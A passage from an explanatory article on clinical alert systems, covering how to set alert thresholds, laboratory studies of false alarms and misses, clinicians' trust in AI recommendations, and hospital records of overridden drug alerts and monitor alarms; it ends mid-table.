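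She can also order a test before deciding whether to treat the patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive one probability threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test. A 14% chance of infection may be too low to justify strong antibiotics but high enough to justify a blood test.

### Choosing the threshold

Even if every alert is worth acting on, the threshold may be too low. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives example costs of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing. B is then 80 and C is 5, so an alert is worth acting on if its PPV is above 5/85, or about 6%, which both systems easily exceed.

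If staff acted on every alert, the sensitive system would produce a net benefit of 16 × 80 − 98 × 5, or 790, and the strict one about 862. The sensitive system finds four more cases but raises about 78 more false alerts, so only about 5% of the additional alerts are true, well below the system's average PPV of 14%. With these values of B and C, the additional alerts do more harm than good. They would be worth having only if B were more than about 20 times C.

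Meyer and Kuchar give the general rule for the best threshold. In the notation used here, it is the score at which

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (C / B)

where β is how many times more common that score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. In the example, β is 49 × 5/80, or about 3. For the sensitive system, this means raising the threshold until it catches about 14 cases and raises about 55 false alerts. A rarer condition calls for a higher threshold, and a greater benefit from catching each case calls for a lower one.

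### When staff act on only some alerts

These sums are based on staff acting on every alert. Suppose, for illustration, that they instead act on 30% of the sensitive system's alerts and 80% of the strict system's.

| System | True alerts | Share acted on (assumed) | Cases treated | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 16 | 30% | 4.8 | 29 |
| Strict | 12 | 80% | 9.6 | 16 |

The strict system now leads to twice as many treated cases, although it detects fewer. The sensitive system would lead to more only if staff acted on over 60% of its alerts, since 60% of its 16 true alerts is 9.6, the number of cases treated under the strict system. The strict threshold would still help without the strict system's slightly better detector. Raising the sensitive system's threshold to the same specificity would give about 10.6 true alerts, and staff who acted on 80% of them would treat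 about 8.4 cases.

The example's biggest omission is the cases that clinicians find without an alert. If they found half of the cases that alerts hadn't led them to treat, the totals would be 12.4 for the sensitive system and 14.8 for the strict one, and the strict system's lead would shrink from 4.8 cases to 2.4. The software would also contribute less than the table suggests if staff acted mainly on alerts about patients they were already worried about.

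The example also assumes that staff choose which alerts to act on at random. Staff who responded to 30 per cent of the sensitive system's 114 alerts would act on about 34, enough to include all 16 true ones. A clinician who could pick out the true alerts at a glance would therefore do better with the sensitive system, even at that response rate.

### How far to trust an alert, and a silence

The number of cases that clinicians find unaided depends partly on how they treat silence, the absence of an alert. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on silence. Meyer later developed this distinction into an account of how people should respond to warnings, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler summarise his argument in *On the Relation Between Reliance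 and Compliance*, compliance should depend on PPV, the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are right. In principle, false alerts are no reason to distrust silence, and misses are no reason to distrust an alert.

When the sensitive system gives no alert, the patient has the condition in 4 of 886 cases, or about 0.45%. For the strict system, the figure is 8 of about 968, or 0.83%. Suppose the benefit of catching a case is 150 times the harm of an unnecessary check, so a check is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1/151, or 0.66%. Without any software, staff should check everybody, because the risk is 2%. With the sensitive system, they can stop checking patients who have no alert, but with the strict system they should keep checking them. A system that raises many false alerts can therefore justify less compliance with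 its alerts, and more reliance on the absence of an alert, than a stricter one. In laboratory experiments, people keep these two responses only partly separate.

Clinicians usually also have their own evidence. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, show how to combine this evidence with an alert system's output by replacing the base rate in the rule for β with the probability of the condition given an alert or no alert. A nurse then needs less other evidence to act after an alert and more when there is no alert.

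With the costs from Wynants and colleagues, a nurse without software should act if her findings are at least 3 times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. After an alert from the sensitive system, she should act unless her findings are at least 2.6 times as common among patients without the condition. If the system gives no alert, she should act only on findings that are about 14 times as common among patients with the condition. These figures assume that her findings are independent of the software's score, both among patients with the condition and among those without it. If she relies on the pulse reading that triggered the alert, she counts the same evidence twice.

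On this account, a nurse may be right either to follow an alert or to override it, depending on what else the nurse knows about the patient.

### The machine and its monitor as one detector

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the machine and the person as a single detector with two stages. An automated monitor examines noisy data and decides whether to sound an alert. The person then examines data that partly overlap with the machine's and confirms or rejects its decision. Designers usually set the threshold to give the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and person together, and argued that accounting for the operator's workload could bring large gains.

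Suppose the staff in the example have time to check only 30 alerts. If they choose at random among the sensitive system's 114, they will find about four cases. The strict system raises only about 32 alerts, so they can check nearly all of them and find about 11. This difference arises even if the staff are neither tired nor distrustful. With time to check every alert, they would find 16 cases with the sensitive system and 12 with the strict one. A threshold that suits a well-staffed ward may therefore be too low for a busy one.

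Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much a person and an alert could gain by working together if the person always gave the alert the right weight. When each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If half the cases are positive and both kinds of error are equally bad, this raises accuracy from 69% to 74%. When the person has a d′ of 1 and the alert has a d′ of 2, the pair can reach only 2.06, which is less than one percentage point more accurate than the alert alone. As in the photograph experiment described earlier, the gain is largest when the two are about equally good.

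These figures are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assumed that the person and the alert have independent information about each case. The alert also discards information by giving only a yes or no. If the person in the first example could see the underlying score and use it perfectly, the pair could reach a d′ of 1.4 instead of 1.3. In practice, people can do worse than they would alone if they give a weak alert too much weight, and worse than the alert alone if they give a strong alert too little.

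### Why designers set thresholds low

Wickens and Colcombe write that designers typically set thresholds low to avoid misses, which they assume are worse than false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) calls this the fail-safe approach and says it explains the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work.

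The weight designers give to a miss can greatly change how a system performs. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, calculated the threshold that would minimise the weighted total of one model's errors. When a miss counted the same as a false alert, the best threshold was 0.48. The model then caught 50% of cases, and 61% of its alerts were correct. When a miss counted five times as much as a false alert, the best threshold was 0.14. The model then caught almost every case, but only 41% of its alerts were correct.

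Fear of blame gives designers another reason to choose a low threshold. Investigators can trace the failure to the software if a patient deteriorates without an alert, but if a nurse ignored an alert, the record shows a correct warning and a human mistake. At the assumed response rates, the sensitive system misses 4 cases and staff ignore about 11 of its true alerts, leaving 15 patients untreated. The strict system misses 8 and staff ignore about 2, leaving 10 untreated. A designer whose employer or regulator counts only the software's misses would choose the sensitive system, even though it leaves more patients untreated.

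Designers can instead choose a threshold based on how many false alerts staff can tolerate. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) tests this approach on a model that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. At one setting, the model raised about one false alert for every four hours of monitoring, but it caught only 96 of 589 episodes (16%), and only 14% of its alerts were true. The researchers note that they did not weigh the harm of missed warnings against the harm of unnecessary ones. Without that comparison, designers can limit how often the software interrupts staff, but they can't tell whether fewer interruptions are worth the additional misses.

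## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and misses

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, so designers need to know how people react to each kind of error. They can't easily learn this from hospital records, because wards with many false alerts also differ from other wards in their patients, staff and workload. In a laboratory, researchers can control how often an alarm gives false alerts and how often it misses events, while keeping everything else the same.

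### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may respond slowly to true ones or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and usually trace the name to Breznitz (1984). It is one possible cause of alert fatigue. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that the effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions.

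*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while working on computer tasks. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered roughly a quarter of them. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

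Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time. A person who matches by answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When alarms all look alike, the best strategy is to answer all of them or none. Matching makes more sense if people have some idea which alarms are true.

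Average response rates can also make matching look more common than it is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A red light indicated that a container was faulty, and the students could not check whether the alarm was true. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms in the 10% group and nearly all of them in the 70% and 90% groups.

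In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, the average response rate was close to what matching would predict. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms and three answered nearly all of them. The other 16 used a mixed strategy, answering some alarms and ignoring others, and most of them answered more than matching would predict. A ward's average response rate can hide similar differences. If nurses answer half of all alarms, each nurse may be answering half, or half the nurses may be answering every alarm and the rest none.

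Ignoring alarms helped students with their other task, ordering chemicals. The three groups with the least reliable alarms got more of it done. In further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check each alarm against other data, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. The effort a check took made no difference, but adding another task changed how students responded. Nurses can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient, so the effect on a ward may depend heavily on how busy they are.

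### Two aids with the same accuracy

To compare false alarms with misses fairly, researchers need two systems that are equally accurate but make opposite errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, built such a pair. They gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target under control at the top of a screen. They also had to monitor a deliberately hard-to-read gauge at the bottom and press a key when its value left a permitted range, which changed on every trial.

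After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group worked unaided. Each of the other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one made only false alarms, and one made only misses. The two imperfect aids were each right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was right.

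| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Students' d′ | Seconds to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (to the failure itself) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| False alarms only | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Misses only | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students with the false-alarm aid were significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid or no aid. The difference between the latter two groups could be due to chance. Neither imperfect aid achieved augmentation, which is unsurprising because the d′ of each aid alone works out at about 1.4, less than half that of the unaided students.

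The cry-wolf effect in this experiment mostly slowed responses. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still pressed the key after 93% of its true alarms, but they took more than four times as long as students whose aid was prone to misses. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge first. The checking did not reliably prevent errors, since they also pressed the key after 35% of the false alarms.

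Students with the miss-prone aid, by contrast, responded immediately to every one of its few alarms. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge themselves. But this vigilance also led them to report a failure on 18% of the trials where nothing was wrong, and Dixon and colleagues found that their tracking got worse.

The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. More surprisingly, even on trials with no failure and no alarm, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, whereas misses reduced only reliance on silence.

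Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their evidence is good for the gauge task but weaker for the tracking task, where the two imperfect aids did not differ significantly. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking, which makes that aid look a little better.

An earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched a set of gauges. Over ten gauge failures, one aid made three false alarms and one miss, and another made three misses and one false alarm. Pilots inspecting a target took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 4 seconds for the miss-prone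 aid. Pilots without any aid took 19 seconds to look after a failure began, so the false-alarm-prone aid hardly drew their attention any sooner than having no aid.

While busy, pilots detected 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58% with the miss-prone aid, compared with 92% without an aid. When they were not busy, every group detected all failures. Wickens and colleagues also found that during quiet periods, pilots looked at the gauges 6% of the time with a perfect aid, 11% with the false-alarm-prone aid, 13% with no aid and 19% with the miss-prone aid. False alarms thus used up most of the attention that an aid should have freed, although each pilot encountered only a few errors and the groups were small.

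### Whether distrust of alarms spreads to silence

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people distrust the system when it was silent, contrary to Meyer's account. Rice and McCarley, in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011), suggested that this happens because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Dixon and colleagues had suggested something similar, and added that users annoyed by false alarms may come to see the whole system as error-prone.

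A simpler possible explanation is that the interruptions themselves made tracking harder, since the false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment gave 72 spoken alerts and the miss-prone aid gave only eight.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested the explanation about noticing by making false alarms and misses equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image they saw a red light, meaning the digit was there, or a green light, meaning it was not. After each answer they learned whether they had been right. In two of the four groups, the green light was right 90% of the time, while the red light was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The green light influenced the answers of students who saw the more accurate red light, but had no detectable influence on those who saw the less accurate one, even though the green light was equally accurate for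 both groups.

In the other two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green light between 75% and 95% and kept the red one at 90%. This did not significantly change how students responded to red. The effect therefore ran in only one direction, as it had for Dixon and colleagues, even though all errors were equally easy to see. Wiczorek and colleagues accept that people might still pay more attention to alarms than to silence. They also suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check for themselves. If so, the effect could be stronger in a hospital, where a miss can be fatal.

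With 15 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance. A later study, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, mostly failed to find a broader difference between false alarms and misses. Participants screened simulated baggage with an aid prone to one error or the other. When a bag contained a target, they responded faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither their speed nor their accuracy showed that false alarms were generally worse than misses.

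The two responses are evidently not completely independent, since false alarms reduced reliance on silence in experiments with quite different tasks. It is less clear whether people have two kinds of trust that influence each other or a single level of trust that affects their behaviour in two ways. Dixon and colleagues say that their data cannot rule out the second view. Either way, a low alarm threshold may fail to free staff from routine checks, even if the system almost never misses a case, because false alarms make them doubt that silence means nothing is wrong.

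### How a ward differs from these experiments

Half of the trials in the gauge experiment contained a failure, so 56% of the false-alarm aid's alarms were true. For many clinical alerts, the share that are true is much lower. Students who slowed down when 44% of alarms were false might have stopped responding altogether if 90% had been false. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. Misses would be harder to notice on a ward, because the absence of an alert is nearly always correct when few patients have the condition.

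Clinicians also don't see a green or red screen after every decision. A nurse who goes to the bedside may find out within a minute that an alert was false, whereas a missed infection may become apparent only days later, on another ward. In practice, false alarms are therefore likely to be much more noticeable than misses, a difference that Wiczorek and colleagues took care to remove in the laboratory.

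Feedback changes how people use an aid. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products with an aid that was either more or less accurate than they were. Without feedback, students used the better aid too little. They trusted it about as much as their own judgement, although it was considerably more accurate. Feedback after each decision increased their trust in the better aid, their use of it and their accuracy, but it did not stop students from using the worse aid. Most alarm experiments give this sort of feedback, so they may overstate how well people would use good systems without it.

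Finally, the students had no expertise and no patient to look after. An experienced nurse may recognise a false alarm from the shape of a heart trace, and so safely ignore many that a student would have to check. But she may also be too quick to dismiss an alarm that resembles earlier false ones. Student experiments can't show which of these effects matters more.

### Misses that nobody discovers

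The students with the miss-prone aid discovered its errors and compensated by watching the gauge. Users who never discover a miss have no reason to become more careful and may overlook the case the aid missed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this with professional mammogram readers in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The software marked areas that might contain cancer, and was an older type of aid than the AI in the Swedish and German screening studies. An earlier trial with 50 readers had found that the software had no significant effect on their sensitivity or specificity, but it had missed too few cancers for the researchers to see what happened when it missed one.

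They therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, so that the software missed 20 of the cancers. On 11 of these it marked only the wrong places, and on nine it marked nothing. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's marks, without knowing it would perform so badly. They recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

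| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Even excluding those six, readers with the software recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

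Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers may reflect differences between the readers. Those with the software also recalled slightly fewer healthy women and fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, though chance could explain both differences. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers is due to that reluctance, the lack of marks accounts for roughly 16 of the 25 points. The cases were also unusual, since half were cancers and the software missed two-thirds of them.

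Some readers did not notice that the software was missing more cancers than in the earlier trial. Only ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers in both trials. Five said its marks had been more useful this time because there were fewer distracting marks.

These readers need not have been complacent, because the software usually marked healthy images too, which had made an unmarked image a fairly good sign that the woman was healthy. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe several ways in which a machine's miss can lead its user to miss the same thing. The user may stop searching early. She may dismiss a doubtful spot because the machine did not mark it. She may also become stricter about what she recalls unprompted, to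 keep the total number of recalls down now that the machine prompts some. None of these requires blind trust in the machine, and Alberdi and colleagues report that such errors occurred even among readers who said they distrusted it.

False marks can add to the problem. If one correct mark appears among several obviously wrong ones, the reader may dismiss them all, which is a cry-wolf effect within a single image. Checking false marks also takes time the reader could have spent searching the rest of the image.

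Alberdi and colleagues warn that asking readers to record their own decision first may not be enough to prevent these errors, because the extra step adds to time pressure and a reader may still wait for a mark before recalling a patient in a borderline case. Better warnings about the software's limits may not be enough either. Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which participants knew that an automated aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right, yet many still failed to act when the aid gave no alert, or followed it when it was wrong.

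### Trust after an error

Trust usually falls when people discover an error, but researchers disagree about how it changes afterwards. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) summarises several recent experiments. Yang and colleagues found that people adjust their trust from one interaction to the next and react especially strongly to failures. Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew as people repeatedly received accurate advice. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system, and that it sometimes fell even while the system was improving.

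If trust recovers this slowly, and a hospital installs a system with too many false alerts and fixes it six months later, staff may not respond to it as they would have if it had worked well from the start. A system's early errors may matter more than its average error rate suggests.

A study by Choudhury and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, and accepted or rejected the advice. They also rated it on three questions about trust, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7. They learned whether the advice was right only after rating it. The AI was wrong on 11 of the 21 cases. The study tested recommendations rather than alerts, but it shows how clinicians respond to a run of errors they know about.

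The clinicians accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Their trust scores were about 0.8 points lower for the wrong recommendations, so they could partly tell that these were worse. They often accepted them anyway, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the wrong recommendations may have looked plausible or been hard to check, or that accepting them may have saved effort.

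Participants saw one of two series of cases, both beginning with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In one series, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four cases and dropped to 3.6 on the fifth. In the other, it started at 4.8 and was about 3.5 on the fifth. Participants gave their ratings before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong, so they must have found something doubtful in the recommendation itself. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted it.

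After that, trust kept falling in one series, ending at 3.2, but did not decline overall in the other, ending at 4.3. The two series differed in their patients and in the position of the later errors, and only one had a 45-second time limit, so the study can't show why trust diverged. Declining trust was arguably the better response, because the AI was wrong more often than it was right. On the 17th case, when the AI gave correct advice in both series, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it despite the earlier errors.

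Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next. Participants may have carried forward their latest impression of the AI, or some people may give higher ratings than others. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between correct and wrong advice. This would fit the idea that people need to know the field to judge an AI's output.

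The study was a small pilot that recruited people through an online panel and did not verify their credentials. Participants failed to record 50 decisions in time, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Leaving them out changes the results only slightly, to 87% of correct recommendations accepted and 52% of wrong ones. A more serious limitation is that participants had to accept or reject the advice whole, so the experiment could not record partial acceptance or a decision to wait. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice and rejected another part, or waited before acting.

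## Hospital records of overridden alerts and alarms

Hospitals have years of records of how clinicians responded to real alerts, whereas laboratory experiments on alarms are short and mostly test students. Many of these records come from systems that don't use AI, such as software that checks prescriptions against fixed rules and bedside monitors that sound when a heart rate or oxygen level crosses a set limit. The records show that clinicians dismiss most alerts of some kinds and respond slowly to many alarms, but it is much harder to tell whether fatigue is the reason.

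### How many overrides are mistakes

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. To find out how many of these overrides are mistakes, someone has to judge them against what is known about the patient.

Nanji and colleagues analysed more than 157,000 alerts shown to 1,718 clinicians at outpatient clinics around Boston, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. The clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. If that share holds for all the overrides, the clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the alerts they saw (47% of 52%).

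Another study, summarised by Pharmaceutical Press, covered 382 alerts in an emergency department over ten months. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of all the alerts, and the researchers thought staff responded correctly in most cases.

The emergency department had a much higher override rate than the Boston clinics, but a smaller share of its overrides were probably mistakes. At most 28 of its overrides, or about 8%, were of appropriate alerts, whereas reviewers faulted 47% of the overrides in Boston.

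### Overload and desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for high override rates. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which alerts lose their effect as people get used to them. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Hospitals should cut uninformative alerts if staff are overloaded, and might retire old alerts or change how they look if staff are desensitised.

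The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners, who saw nearly 100,000 patients. The clinicians received 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

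If overload caused overrides, clinicians should accept alerts less often when they have more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. Ancker and colleagues could not read more than a million alerts to see which were informative, so they counted repeats, which are alerts that a clinician had already seen for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

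| Measure | Median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patients' average number of conditions (an index) | 0.3 | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Patients per year | 790 | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |

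After adjustment for the other factors, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload, measured by patients or visits, made no difference. The effect of patients' other conditions was large but not quite statistically significant after adjustment.

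If extra reminders cause clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 25% of them acts on 0.75 per visit. If a fourth reminder cuts her acceptance rate by 30%, to 17.5%, she acts on only 0.70 per visit, and some of the reminders she now ignores may be more important than the new one.

But these figures compare different clinicians, and low acceptance could also be a cause of frequent reminders. A reminder that a clinician ignores may come up again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders might see more repeats and more reminders per visit. Simple overload also doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the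 reason is an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took. Unmeasured differences could also explain part of the fall in acceptance.

A small study by Miller and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence for overload. Expert reviewers judged which overrides of interaction warnings for warfarin, a blood thinner, were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

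The New York drug alerts provide little evidence about either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, a gap that remained after adjustment. After overriding a drug alert for a patient, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. This could reflect fatigue, or it could reflect consistent judgment, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide differently at each renewal.

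### New reminders over time

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following newly introduced reminders from the month they first appeared. Only six had been in use for at least six months and had been shown to enough clinicians, often enough, for the analysis. If clinicians became desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined.

Only one of the six reminders followed that pattern, a 2012 reminder to vaccinate patients over 65 against flu. The researchers think acceptance fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. For two other reminders, acceptance rose for six months and then declined, both slowly. The remaining three showed no clear trend.

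This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to a particular reminder, though it comes from only six reminders and 46 clinicians. It is weaker evidence against desensitisation to alerts in general. The health centres had used electronic records since 2003, and their clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year. If the clinicians had already stopped paying attention to alerts, they might have rarely accepted a new reminder even on its first day, leaving little room for decline. Ancker and colleagues accept that such heavy exposure may have masked effects of both kinds.

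*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that physicians became less responsive to alerts over time. The study followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as the record system alerted them to patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each two-week period before levelling off, and was still 35% in the last week. Ancker and colleagues give the fall as 2.7% a week, but 36 weeks at that pace would have left the rate at about 19%. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much further, from about 33% to 9%.

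Desensitisation would explain the falling response rate, but the steeper fall in referrals suggests that the alerts also became less useful. A physician who has already referred her most suitable patients, or asked them and heard no, will find fewer to refer later, and may reasonably pay the alerts less attention. The researchers assigned physicians at random to receive the alerts, but comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations because physicians without alerts had nothing to respond to. Introducing the alerts to some physicians months after others could have separated them. Desensitisation would be the likelier cause if the late starters had initially responded at the original 50%, and a shrinking supply of suitable patients would be likelier if they had started at 35%.

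Ignoring one of these trial alerts does the patient little harm, because joining a trial is optional. Physicians might respond for longer to an alert about a dangerous drug, or they might tire of it sooner if it interrupted them more often.

### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software does. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. It also reports that a nurse on duty reacts to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient, and that nurses spend 35% of their working time doing so. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that hospitalized children outside intensive care generate up to 152 alarms each per day, and that as few as 1% of these are clinically important.

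Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the patient. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms from devices that measure pulse and blood oxygen in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, tested whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses' responses. They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They then reviewed the recordings to judge whether each alarm was valid (it correctly reported the child's condition) and whether it was actionable (it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have).

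In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a child's condition were valid, but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. Most of the intensive-care alarms correctly reported an event, such as a child's heart rate crossing the limit, that nobody needed to act on. A more accurate sensor would not have prevented those alarms, though a different limit might have.

The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was with the child. They grouped these alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

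| Place | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Potentially critical alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
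| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The increase in response time was significant in both places in a statistical model.

Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain these results, but their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The previous alarms also came from the same child. A nurse who has found a loose sensor on a restless toddler four times has good reason to take longer to answer the fifth alarm. Alarm fatigue would probably also slow her response to other patients' alarms, which the study did not examine.

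A larger study by Bonafide's group was able to adjust for more of these factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the group filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. The table shows the factors that did.

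| Factor | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
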